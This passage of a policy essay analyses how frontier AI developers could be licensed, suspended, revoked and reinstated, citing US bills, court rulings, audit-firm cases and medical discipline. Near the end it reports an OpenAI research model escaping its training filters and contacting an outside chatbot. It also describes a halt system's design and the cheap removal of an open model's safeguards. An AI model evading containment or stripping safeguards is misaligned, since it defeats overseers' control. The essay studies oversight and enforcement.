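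Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wants a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can when a workplace is urgently dangerous, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take the model down first, and the developer to be able to challenge that quickly in court afterwards.

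The workplace comparison is more useful than either of them allows. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the labor secretary must ask a court to stop an imminent danger, but the judge can issue a first order, lasting at most five days, without first notifying the employer. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the delay that worries Mowshowitz if a judge were always on call and could issue the first order without a finished technical report.

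Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by any other department or official. If Commerce could still send a letter like the one in June, the critics would have less to fear, but Anthropic would gain little protection. A revised draft should make clear whether the ban limits those existing powers.

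The company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Cimino wants it to be clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds. He offered only further discussion of the burden of proof in court.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Senate majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third version, a bill on catastrophic risks. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing such risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. A developer could challenge that decision in federal court, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

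This sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's draft, because the government would decide first and the company would have to sue. But the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. A right to go to court could mean anything from a full rehearing within a week to a deferential review months later.

The senators had been close to proposing a bill, but by late October disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. The top Democrat on Cruz's committee has announced a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The table compares the proposals as they stood in October.

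| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model first | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government |
| When a court becomes involved | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Before any restriction | After the decision, if the company sues |
| How closely the court looks | Deferentially | Afresh, without deference | Not known |
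| Other federal action on the same ground | Barred | Reportedly barred, though Anthropic says other powers remain | Not known |

### Fines after *SEC v. Jarkesy*

Who decides also depends on the sanction. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, had accused hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of fraud, tried the case before its own in-house judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had a right to a jury trial in federal court. The Seventh Amendment protects that right in the kinds of lawsuits that English common-law courts once heard. The Court found that this case qualified because the fine was meant to punish and deter, and the accusation closely resembled a common-law claim for fraud.

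An AI authority should therefore expect to need a court for its larger fines, especially if it accuses a developer of deceiving people. A fine for filing a safety report late might not need one, because common law had no duty to file such reports. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers for breaking new workplace safety rules without a jury. The Court did not overrule that case in *Jarkesy*, but it read it narrowly, so a legislator would be unwise to rely on it.

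The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the problem by making the Attorney General sue for penalties. However, in a lawsuit over breach of a final emergency order, the court may not re-examine whether the order was valid, so a jury could decide whether the developer disobeyed the order but not whether the secretary had good reason to issue it.

Suspending a licence is less likely than a fine to require a jury. A suspension that protects the public takes no money from the developer and works much like an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without a jury. The government can also argue that a licence is a permission it grants, and that officials have long decided who should keep one. SEC v. Jarkesy does not settle this, because the Supreme Court's reasoning was about the fine, although the Securities and Exchange Commission had also barred Jarkesy from the securities industry.

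A developer could reply that it built its model with its own money, and that Congress cannot turn a lawful business into a government privilege just by requiring a licence. That argument would be strongest against a six-month suspension imposed purely as punishment, and should be weaker against a precautionary suspension that ends when the danger ends.

*Jarkesy* could therefore make a mild sanction harder to impose than a severe one. A modest fine might require a year and a jury trial, while a suspension might require only a letter, which would give an impatient official a reason to skip the fine. Congress could weaken that incentive by letting a developer waive its right to a trial and accept a fixed fine for a late report, which most companies would probably do if the fine were small.

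### Independent regulators after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley called for an independent body to license AI developers. For decades, Congress had tried to make agencies independent by putting several commissioners in charge for fixed terms and forbidding the president to dismiss them without good cause. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended that method for most agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

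President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, saying that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected commissioners like her from dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in court, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use that power.

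An AI regulator that wrote licence conditions and suspended developers would use the same powers. Congress could still call it independent, give it five expert members and stagger their terms, but a president could dismiss any member who refused to suspend a disfavoured company. A separate tribunal inside the executive branch would probably have the same weakness, because the opinion also treats in-house adjudication as an executive function.

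The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling left open whether Congress can restrict the removal of judges on specialist bodies outside the ordinary federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court. It also treated the Federal Reserve separately, and a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to remove stayed in office for the time being (National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Fed's defenders can point to national banks from the early republic, but an AI regulator has no such precedent. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

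Congress might be able to protect a body that only investigates from presidential control. The opinion cites an earlier case that distinguished suing companies, which is an executive function, from gathering information to help Congress legislate. A technical office might therefore be able to test models and publish its findings without answering to the president, as long as someone else decided how to act on them. Such an office would not prevent a politically motivated suspension, but it would make one harder to justify.

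Drafters should also plan for a court striking down a regulator's protection from removal by the president. The Supreme Court has usually removed only the unlawful protection and kept the rest of the agency. Congress might therefore create a powerful AI commission because it trusted the members' independence, then find that the president controls it. The law could transfer the power to suspend licences to a court if this happens.

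### Retaliation and delay

Recent evidence supports the fear of political retaliation. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, although an appeals court upheld a separate Pentagon designation a month later. The Center for American Progress imagines less visible abuses, in which a president secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats, or holds back one company's model while a rival in which his family has invested goes ahead.

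The Center suggests that Congress might override a president's restriction on a model, but a judge is a more practical check. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without passing a new statute. An override would therefore need either the signature of the president who imposed the restriction or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The fear of delay depends more on what could go wrong than on anything courts have done so far. In the earlier example of a possible $50 billion disaster, each day of waiting costs an expected $10 million and saves the developer $5 million. Waiting three days for a judge therefore has a net cost of $15 million, a tenth of what a mistaken 30-day suspension would cost the developer. If the judge prevented one such suspension in every ten cases, the savings would cover the cost of waiting in all ten.

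The sum is valid only if each day is equally dangerous, and some days are more dangerous than others. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, thousands of people could download them before a judge has read the papers. In such a case, an official needs the power to act alone, but only until a judge can take over.

### A short suspension followed by a court

In an emergency, the US Attorney General can approve foreign-intelligence surveillance without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The surveillance must stop if the court refuses or has not approved it by then. The court normally hears only the government, but an AI law based on this model should let the developer appear too.

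In one design, an official could suspend a model for up to 10 days, but only a federal judge could extend the suspension or revoke the licence. The table compares this design with the other two.

| Case | Official for 10 days, then a judge | FRONTIER Act | Judge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 | Commerce needs a judge's approval by 22 June | No ordinary court review before a final order | Commerce must show its evidence before the shutdown |
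| A model is helping people break into hospital networks | Stops the same day | Stops the same day | Stops when a judge agrees, perhaps within hours |
| A secretary has a grudge and weak evidence | Up to 10 days offline | Up to 45 days offline without ordinary court review | The model stays online |
| An official protects a friendly company | No suspension | No suspension | No suspension |

The 10-day limit would reduce the harm an official with a grudge could do, but would not eliminate it. At Anthropic's revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, an order against all its models could cost the company about $1.8 billion in revenue over 10 days, compared with about $8.3 billion over 45 days. The law would also need the FRONTIER Act's ban on a second order based on the same facts, because otherwise an official could start the 10 days again.

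The judge should need less proof to extend a suspension than to revoke a licence. Reasonable grounds might be enough for the first 90 days, but to revoke a licence, the government should have to show that its case is more likely than not true. If the judge needed more time, the law could allow one short extension, as the federal rules do for temporary restraining orders. Otherwise the suspension could lapse because the court was busy, and a dangerous model could go back online. Having a court decide on revocation also avoids the main problems raised by *Jarkesy* and *Slaughter*. Countries without those constraints could use a specialist tribunal instead.

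Courts will not always be a strong check. Judges often defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court did in the Pentagon case. They also review only the orders that officials issue. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a request, so there was no order to review. A 10-day power would be enough to make such requests persuasive, particularly just before a launch. Congress could require officials to put every request to delay or limit a model in writing and send a copy to the relevant committees.

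No decider in the table helps when an official refuses to act against a friendly company. *Slaughter* treats the choice to sue as a core executive power, so Congress would struggle to give that choice to someone the president does not control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary does not have to answer a verifier's warning of imminent danger. Congress could require a written answer within a week and let the verifier send the same warning to the committees.

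## Deciding whether to revoke or to reinstate

Whoever can revoke a licence must judge whether to trust the holder with one. A suspension is enough if the developer can correct the fault and is likely to do so. Revocation makes more sense if the fault lies with the people who run the company, because repairing one model would still leave them in charge of later ones.

### Signs that a holder is unfit

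Regulators in older fields mainly ask whether the licence holder broke the rules on purpose, lied to the regulator, had done the same thing before, or failed to correct the fault after a warning. Under US federal law, an agency need not offer the holder a chance to comply if the breach was wilful. A company that misread a rule will probably follow it once an official explains it, but the authority has less reason to expect that from a company that knowingly broke the rule.

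Lying to the regulator is serious even if nobody gets hurt, because an authority can inspect only a small part of what a developer does and relies on the developer's reports for the rest. US rules on storing spent nuclear fuel, reposted by CustomsMobile, let the regulator revoke a licence for a material false statement in the application, or for any later discovery that would have justified refusing the licence. CustomsMobile's *Modification and revocation of licenses* gives the same grounds for people who operate reactors and adds wilful violations, but each ground can also lead to a suspension or a change in the licence.

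An AI authority could use the ground about later discoveries against a developer that hid a dangerous capability when it applied. Congress should limit this ground to facts that existed when the developer applied. Safety standards for AI will probably rise quickly, and a developer that honestly met the earlier standards should get a chance to catch up before it loses its licence.

It is hard to judge whether a company has repeated a breach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instructs its staff to treat a breach as repetitive only if a reasonable correction of an earlier breach would have prevented it. If a worker ignores a maintenance procedure a year after a colleague ignored a radiation procedure, the company has not necessarily repeated a breach. Staff also consider whether the earlier correction was reasonable when the company made it, even if it later failed. The company cannot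 use that defence for the most significant faults, which it must prevent from recurring.

The NRC's staff can be lenient even about a wilful breach if the company found it, reported it promptly and took action strong enough to deter other employees. The culprit must also have acted alone, without managers' involvement, and a lack of supervision must not be to blame. The NRC uses these conditions to decide whether a fairly minor breach needs a formal notice, which is a much milder sanction than revocation. The same conditions would still help an AI authority judge whether the dishonesty was one employee's or the company's.

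A holder can also become unfit by accumulating smaller faults. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023) draws its recommendations from a panel of 40 people who served on or worked for American medical boards. It advises boards to consider revocation when a doctor repeatedly commits lesser wrongs, especially after attempts at remedial training. A 2007 study by Grant and Alfred, summarised in California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, also recommended rehabilitating doctors whose conduct could improve and revoking the licences of those who kept incurring penalties.

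### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer reports a security incident 12 days late because the employee responsible had left and nobody had taken over the job. The company notices the lapse, sends the report and assigns two people to the task. A warning is enough. If another report is late eight months afterwards because both of them are on holiday, the authority could reasonably call that a repetition and impose a fine. If the second report were late because a cyberattack had shut down the company's email, that would be a different fault, not a repetition.

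At another company, a test shows that a new model can break into hospital networks. The head of testing removes the result from the file sent to the authority, and engineers quietly repair the model before its release. The model may now be safe, but the authority cannot tell what else is missing from the company's files. The authority should suspend the company licence while inspectors check the files. If the company discovered the deletion itself, reported it within days and dismissed the head of testing, it should probably keep its licence. If the chief executive ordered the deletion, the authority would be justified in revoking the licence.

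In the last case, the authority suspends a hosted model. The chief executive thinks the order is unlawful and reopens the model to customers while the company's lawsuit is pending. Revocation is justified even if the model later proves harmless, because the company could have asked the court for a stay and has shown that a suspension will not stop it. The case is hardest if the court later finds that the official who ordered the suspension acted out of a grudge. A judge deciding on revocation should be able to take that into account and impose a fine instead.

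| | Late report | Hidden test | Release in defiance of an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dishonest to the authority? | No | Yes | Not if the company acts openly |
| Repeated? | Not the first time | Unknown until inspectors check other files | Continues every day |
| Corrected? | Yes | The model, but not the false record | No |
| Likely sanction | Warning | Company suspension, then revocation if senior managers were involved | Revocation |

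### Arthur Andersen and ChuoAoyama

These judgments are harder for a company than for a doctor. A company can employ thousands of people who did nothing wrong, and its record may include the acts of people who have left. The cases of two large audit firms show how hard it can be to decide what a firm deserves and to limit the damage to it.

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. As investigators began looking into Enron that autumn, Andersen told its employees to follow its policy on discarding documents, and they destroyed large numbers of them. Prosecutors charged the whole firm in March 2002, a jury convicted it that year, and it lost its audit business. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge had told the jury that it could convict even if Andersen "honestly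 and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful".

The ruling did not clear Andersen. Legal experts told The New York Times that the Court had not settled whether the firm acted with criminal intent. Andersen had earlier paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management and accepted a permanent injunction against further violations. It may well have been unfit to audit anyone. But by the time the Court found that the trial had gone wrong, Andersen had no business left to restore.

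A court can restore an AI developer's licence but not its customers or staff. If a suspension can contain the danger, revocation should therefore wait until the developer has had its appeal. Waiting would not prevent all the damage, because a public accusation alone can frighten customers. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites research by Barton, who found that 95% of the clients who left Arthur Andersen did so after its indictment, though that figure does not separate those who left before the verdict from those who left after it.

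ChuoAoyama, a member of the PwC network, was one of Japan's largest audit firms. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, had overstated its income by about $1.9 billion over five years, and three ChuoAoyama auditors pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. On 10 May 2006 Japan's Financial Services Agency ordered the firm to suspend its audit work for two months from 1 July, though the financial community had expected a modest fine.

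PwC responded by splitting the firm. Most of it reopened as Misuzu, while a smaller new firm, Aarata, took selected clients such as Toyota and Sony. Skinner and Srinivasan counted 469 listed clients before the suspension and 362 a year later across all parts of the old firm, a loss of nearly a quarter. Excluding the 52 clients at Aarata, the loss was about a third. Other large Japanese audit firms typically lost about 1% of their clients in a year.

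Larger and faster-growing companies were more likely to leave, which Skinner and Srinivasan take as a sign that clients were worried about audit quality. The number of clients had barely changed in the previous year, when prosecutors arrested auditors and searched the firm's offices. The suspension therefore seems to have contributed to the departures, but PwC announced the split in the same month and the guilty pleas were recent, so the figures don't show how many clients left because of the suspension.

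ChuoAoyama eventually closed, but the suspension was not the direct cause. Most of the clients affected came back, and Skinner and Srinivasan found no sign that partners were leaving because they feared for the firm. In December 2006, accounting irregularities came to light at Nikko Cordial, another client. PwC announced in February 2007 that the firm, by then renamed Misuzu, would close. Nobody can know whether it would have survived the second scandal if it had kept the clients it lost, but a two-month suspension can evidently do damage that lasts much longer.

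Part of the reason is that Japanese companies had to have an auditor at all times. Many found a temporary replacement for July and August, so by September they had already done some of the work of switching. Customers of a suspended AI model would be in a similar position. A bank that spends two months adapting its software to a competitor's model has less reason to switch back.

ChuoAoyama's record also shows how hard it is to count a merged company's earlier offences. The firm was linked to three scandals before Kanebo, but Chuo, one of the two firms that merged to form it in 2000, was responsible for all three. Chuo brought 310 partners to the merger and Aoyama only 37. It was reasonable to treat the merged firm as a repeat offender, but much less so to treat the former Aoyama auditors that way. An AI authority would face the same problem if a careful developer bought a careless one.

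### When few firms remain

The Japanese regulator had to consider what would happen to ChuoAoyama's clients. It started the suspension on 1 July, after most companies had finished their annual reports and shareholder meetings. It also admitted that some clients might not find a temporary auditor, and Skinner and Srinivasan infer that it did not strictly enforce the rule requiring one.

When a few firms dominate a market, a regulator may hesitate to remove one of them. In August 2005, three months after the Andersen ruling, US prosecutors agreed not to take KPMG to trial over fraudulent tax shelters. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million. A conviction might have reduced the four remaining large audit firms to three, which gave prosecutors a reason for caution.

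The surviving firms may also become less careful. Murase, Numata and Takeda, in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, found that auditors' sensitivity to reputation fell after Misuzu collapsed. This may be because dissatisfied clients had fewer other auditors to switch to.

Frontier AI looks similar. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly ahead in the United States, as the Center for American Progress believes, then revoking one licence would leave two leading developers. Officials might worry about higher prices, losing a military supplier or China taking the lead. A developer that expected them to back down could decide not to take the threat of revocation seriously.

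The counter-argument is that AI customers can switch more easily than audit clients. A new auditor has to learn a company's accounts, but many AI customers can send their requests to a different model after some changes to their software. In Anthropic's own tests in June 2026, several competing models could spot the same flaws as Fable 5, so substitutes already existed for some work. If a developer rents its computing power from a cloud company, that company can rent it to a competitor that needs to serve more customers.

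This argument is persuasive for a customer who uses a model to draft letters, but weaker for an army that has built a model into secret systems, or for a business like Legion LegalTech, which described the loss of Anthropic's models as an "existential" harm within two weeks. Competitors might also lack the capacity to take on millions of users overnight. AI is probably less exposed to the shortage problem than auditing, but an authority would still hesitate to close a leading developer without a plan for its customers.

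The audit firm Misuzu announced its closure in February 2007, finished that year's audits and shut on 31 July, while its staff and clients moved to other firms. Of its 303 listed clients, only 49 are known to have gone to an auditor outside the large international networks. When an AI authority revokes a developer's licence, it could similarly give customers a few months to leave, or let another licensed developer run the company's safe models. This would make the threat of revocation more believable.

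### Endless renewal under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no provision for permanently banning a developer. The nearest thing is a final emergency order that the commerce secretary keeps renewing. Keeping a model offline for three years would take a provisional order, a final order and 11 renewals, assuming each ran for its full term. The secretary would have to publish each renewal and send it to Congress, and the developer could challenge each one in court as a new final order.

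This would amount to revocation for the model, because few customers would want a three-year-old model even if the secretary finally released it. The order would normally also cover new models trained largely on the model's outputs or weights, so it could block the developer's next generation of models. But the developer could keep selling its other models and train new ones from scratch.

The renewed order would also differ from revocation because it would depend on how dangerous the model is, not on how the developer behaved. In the hidden test case, the engineers had repaired the model. If it no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary would have to lift any order, even with the same dishonest managers in charge. A developer that had behaved perfectly could face renewals for years because nobody knew how to make its model safe.

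An authority that can act only against models will be slow to deal with managers who produce one dangerous model after another. A company licence would let it act against the company itself. The argument for relying on fines and criminal law instead is that a hostile official can easily call a company untrustworthy, and the bill gives officials no power to close a company for that reason. If companies were licensed, a court should therefore decide on revocation.

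Congress should also keep renewals from amounting to a revocation without the usual protections. For example, it could require that after a year the secretary prove the danger to a judge, who would decide the question afresh. The bill as written would keep the court's review deferential however long the model had been offline.

### How often disciplined doctors offend again

The case for reinstatement depends partly on how often people misbehave after getting a second chance. Medicine has some evidence on this, though an editorial in the Journal of Medical Regulation, *Addressing Recidivism*, calls the data sparse.

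*An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) found that of 975 doctors and physician assistants disciplined in Washington State between 2008 and 2020, the state's medical commission disciplined 66 (6.8%) again. *Characteristics of Internal Medicine Physicians Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada* reports that 91 of about 780 doctors disciplined there from 2000 to 2013 (roughly 12%) had more than one case. McIntosh and colleagues cite a study limited to American doctors with severe sanctions, about 20% of whom were repeat offenders.

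All these figures probably understate how often doctors misbehave again, because they count only cases that led to discipline. In Washington, discipline came an average of a year and a half after the new complaint, so a doctor first disciplined in 2019 had little time to appear in the data twice. Doctors who had lost their licences also had less opportunity to reoffend. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* describes further obstacles to tracking doctors after remedial courses.

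In Washington, almost half of the repeat discipline followed a failure to comply with an earlier order. Most of the repeat offenders (89%) attracted a complaint within the first five years. The commission considers most failures to comply preventable, and since 2017 it has given each disciplined clinician a compliance officer, an introductory call and regular check-ins.

A Texas neurologist's case shows the danger of relying on time alone to rehabilitate a doctor. At least 17 patients had accused him of sexual misconduct. In 2004 the state medical board barred him from seeing female patients for 10 years. Its former president later said the board had been keen to avoid an appeal because its budget was limited. The neurologist could treat women again from 2014. The next year a male patient complained of similar misconduct, and in 2018 the neurologist lost his licence. McIntosh and colleagues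 conclude that rehabilitation must involve "more than the mere passage of time". They want boards to define successful rehabilitation, have someone identify the cause of the misconduct, and supervise the doctor afterwards.

Unlike a doctor, a company can replace its managers, so the percentages for doctors are weak evidence of how often AI developers would reoffend. But a developer could easily promise a new safeguard to end a suspension and then neglect the safeguard.

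### Conditions for getting a licence back

An authority should state in the suspension order what the developer must do to end the suspension. The FRONTIER Act requires this, and the secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the stated criteria. The criteria should concern only the fault that led to the suspension, unlike the wider promises Anthropic made in June 2026 before its models returned.

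Publishing the criteria would let outsiders see whether officials treated two developers alike, but the bill requires publication only for final orders, with redactions where necessary. For a fault such as a jailbreak, the public version could state how often a safeguard must block attacks without revealing how the attacks work.

An outside verifier should then check the repair. It should keep some of its tests secret until the developer has submitted the repaired version, because a developer that knows every prompt can train the model to refuse those prompts while similar ones still work. If managers have hidden evidence, the verifier would also need to check that those managers had left and that staff could report a dangerous result without a manager's approval.

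A regulator can restore permission in stages, as in the sample ladder of sanctions, and the FRONTIER Act would allow this. The Washington evidence suggests checking the developer most closely just after each stage begins, and making one official responsible for ensuring that it keeps its promises.

The developer also needs an answer by a fixed date. The bill gives the secretary 14 days to answer an application to lift an order, with written reasons either way, but that may be too short to test a complicated repair. A cautious secretary might refuse because the tests were unfinished, though the developer could apply again when it had new results. It would be better to restore low-risk uses within the 14 days and give the verifier more time for the rest.

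Section 8 of the bill does not specify what happens if the secretary misses the deadline. Lifting the order automatically could put a dangerous model back online because an official was slow, while treating silence as a refusal would let the secretary deny an application by ignoring it. Congress could instead send the application straight to a judge.

After a revocation, the company would have to apply for a new licence. American pilots normally have to wait one year before reapplying, and British doctors have to wait five. A five-year wait would be close to a permanent ban for an AI developer, because by then its models would be obsolete and its engineers would have found other jobs. A shorter wait, combined with proof that the company had changed its managers and reporting, would better address the reason for the revocation.

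### Successor companies and banned executives

A developer that loses its licence might move its staff and models into a new company. Similarly, when the audit firm ChuoAoyama was suspended, its clients could legally move to its successor, Aarata, which was free to work during the suspension. Allowing this was defensible, since PwC presented Aarata as the better firm and said it had kept Aarata small to include only staff who met its standards. A ban on every successor would have punished those auditors too.

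The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also bind the developer's affiliates, anyone who takes over its business or rights, and anyone who knowingly helps to break the order, so selling a suspended model to a new company would not release it from the order. However, the bill's definition of an affiliate oddly mentions only control through an intermediary, so a directly owned subsidiary could argue that it was not an affiliate. The order would still bind the subsidiary if it knew of the order and helped the developer to break it.

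The orders attach to the model, so they would not stop the same executives from founding a new company and training another model. A licensing law could disqualify any applicant whose owners or senior managers were responsible for an earlier revocation. Former employees who had no part in the misconduct should remain free to start a competitor, especially if few developers are left.

The authority could also ban individuals. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024) covers orders that restrict a person's work in licensed nuclear activities and require notice of new employment. It also includes a chart for setting the length of a ban. In the hidden test case, an AI authority could bar the chief executive from running any licensed developer for five years. The company could keep its licence under new management, so its customers and other staff would suffer less and officials would have less reason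 to hesitate to act.

Such a ban would need its own hearing, because a company under threat has an incentive to blame a junior employee. It would also have to cover control of the company and not only job titles, because a founder who holds most of the voting shares could step down as chief executive and still choose the successor.

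## Enforcing the order while models keep running

Revoking a developer's licence or banning its chief executive makes certain conduct unlawful, but somebody still has to turn the models off. When the developer loses its licence, copies of a model may be running in several places, and the developer may control only some of them. The table shows who could stop each kind of copy. The speeds are rough estimates and assume that those who can stop the model are willing to.

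| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Minutes to hours | Whatever users have already made with it |
| A cloud partner's servers | The partner or the developer | Minutes to hours | The same |
| A customer's own machines | The customer, unless the developer built in a remote control | Hours to months | Copies the customer keeps |
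| Inside the company, for research | The developer | Seconds to hours | Research on other models |
| Downloaded open weights | Each person who holds a copy | Hours to months for each user | Copies whose holders refuse or stay hidden |
| A stolen copy | The thief, or whoever supplies the thief's computing power | Hours, once someone finds it | Copies that nobody finds |
| A new model trained on its outputs | The new model's developer | Depends on that developer | The answers already collected |

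### Servers that the developer and its partners control

A hosted public service is the easiest to stop. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide within seven hours of receiving the commerce secretary's letter, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The company probably spent part of that time working out that it could not separate foreign users from Americans.

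If a cloud company runs the model for the developer, the authority should send the order to that company too, because it can shut off the machines if the developer refuses to comply. This would be the quickest way to stop a chief executive who defies the order and reopens the model. But some cloud companies have invested in the developers they serve, as Amazon has in Anthropic, and would lose money by complying. If the developer owns its data centres, the authority might have to get a court order and enforce it on site.

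Research inside the company is harder to stop, because different teams start many separate jobs. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

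OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, describes its new precautions, including a central halt system for research called Control Room. Each time a research job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission, and it blocks the request if staff or a monitoring system have ordered a stop. The check works even if the researcher's own program has no off switch, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explained in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

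According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a job's output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it, and also ends if the halt system itself fails. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. With this system, staff who acted as soon as they saw the September alert could have ended the run within about 19 minutes of the breach. OpenAI says its public services use a more centralised design and that it can already take them offline, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

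Stopping within 35 seconds would satisfy almost any regulator, but that time is counted from when OpenAI decides to stop, and an official order must first reach someone with the authority to obey it. For the most serious alerts from its own monitoring, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A licence could set a similar limit for official orders and require regular drills with an inspector present. The inspector would also have to check that the model isn't restarted, since halting its output leaves its weights in place.

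An order against one model may simply move the work to other models. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By those figures, total use fell only about 2%.

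If the authority has suspended only one model's licence, the developer can lawfully move that model's work to another model. An inspector could not then confirm the suspension by monitoring the data centre's electricity use, because it would hardly change. The inspector would need records of which models were running and how they were made, in case the replacement was a near-copy of the suspended model.

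Some customers run a model on their own machines. Anthropic, for example, cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A developer could supply copies that stop working unless it renews a digital key every month. A suspension would then take effect within weeks, but an army or a hospital might refuse to depend on such a key. The Pentagon has said it feared, among other things, that Anthropic could disable a model during an operation.

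### Copies beyond the developer's reach

Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. On 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published the best recent evidence on getting rid of such weights, in a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove.

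The chairmen write that removing foreign technology takes years once it is deeply embedded, but that replacing AI models can take "months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, misread the report as saying that replacing the models would also take several years. The shorter estimate is closer to what DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

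Finding the copies could take much longer than replacing them. A company can download a model, alter it and rename it without dealing with the developer. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash alone had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only because an independent developer recognised it. If the origin of a famous product's model can go undisclosed, an authority would have little hope of tracing every copy inside hospitals and banks.

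The chairmen recommend a standard for recording where models come from and a "bill of materials" listing the AI in a product. With those records, an authority could at least warn companies that they were using a revoked model. The records would not help against a criminal who wanted to keep using it.

An authority couldn't rely on the model's built-in safeguards either. The chairmen's report describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. An order that let people run downloaded weights only with the original safeguards would therefore depend on the users' honesty.

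A thief has more reason than a hospital to hide a copy of a model. Serving a frontier model to many users takes a lot of specialised chips, and if a thief rents them, the cloud company could discover the copy and close the account within hours. A foreign intelligence service with its own data centre would not face that risk.

A rival doesn't need the weights if it can train its own model on the original's answers. The chairmen say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had collected answers from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Shutting down the original model stops further collection but doesn't affect the answers already collected or the models trained on them.

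### Testing the FRONTIER Act against open weights

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order normally covers every altered version of the named model, even one that somebody has compressed or merged with another model. This applies regardless of when the developer made the alteration.

The rule for models trained largely on the named model's outputs or weights is narrower, because it applies only to models developed after the order. If a developer had trained a small imitation of its model a week before the order, the secretary would have to name the imitation separately.

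Under a separate rule, the order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It binds anyone else only if they know about the order and act together with one of those parties, as a cloud company would if it knowingly kept serving a suspended model for its developer.

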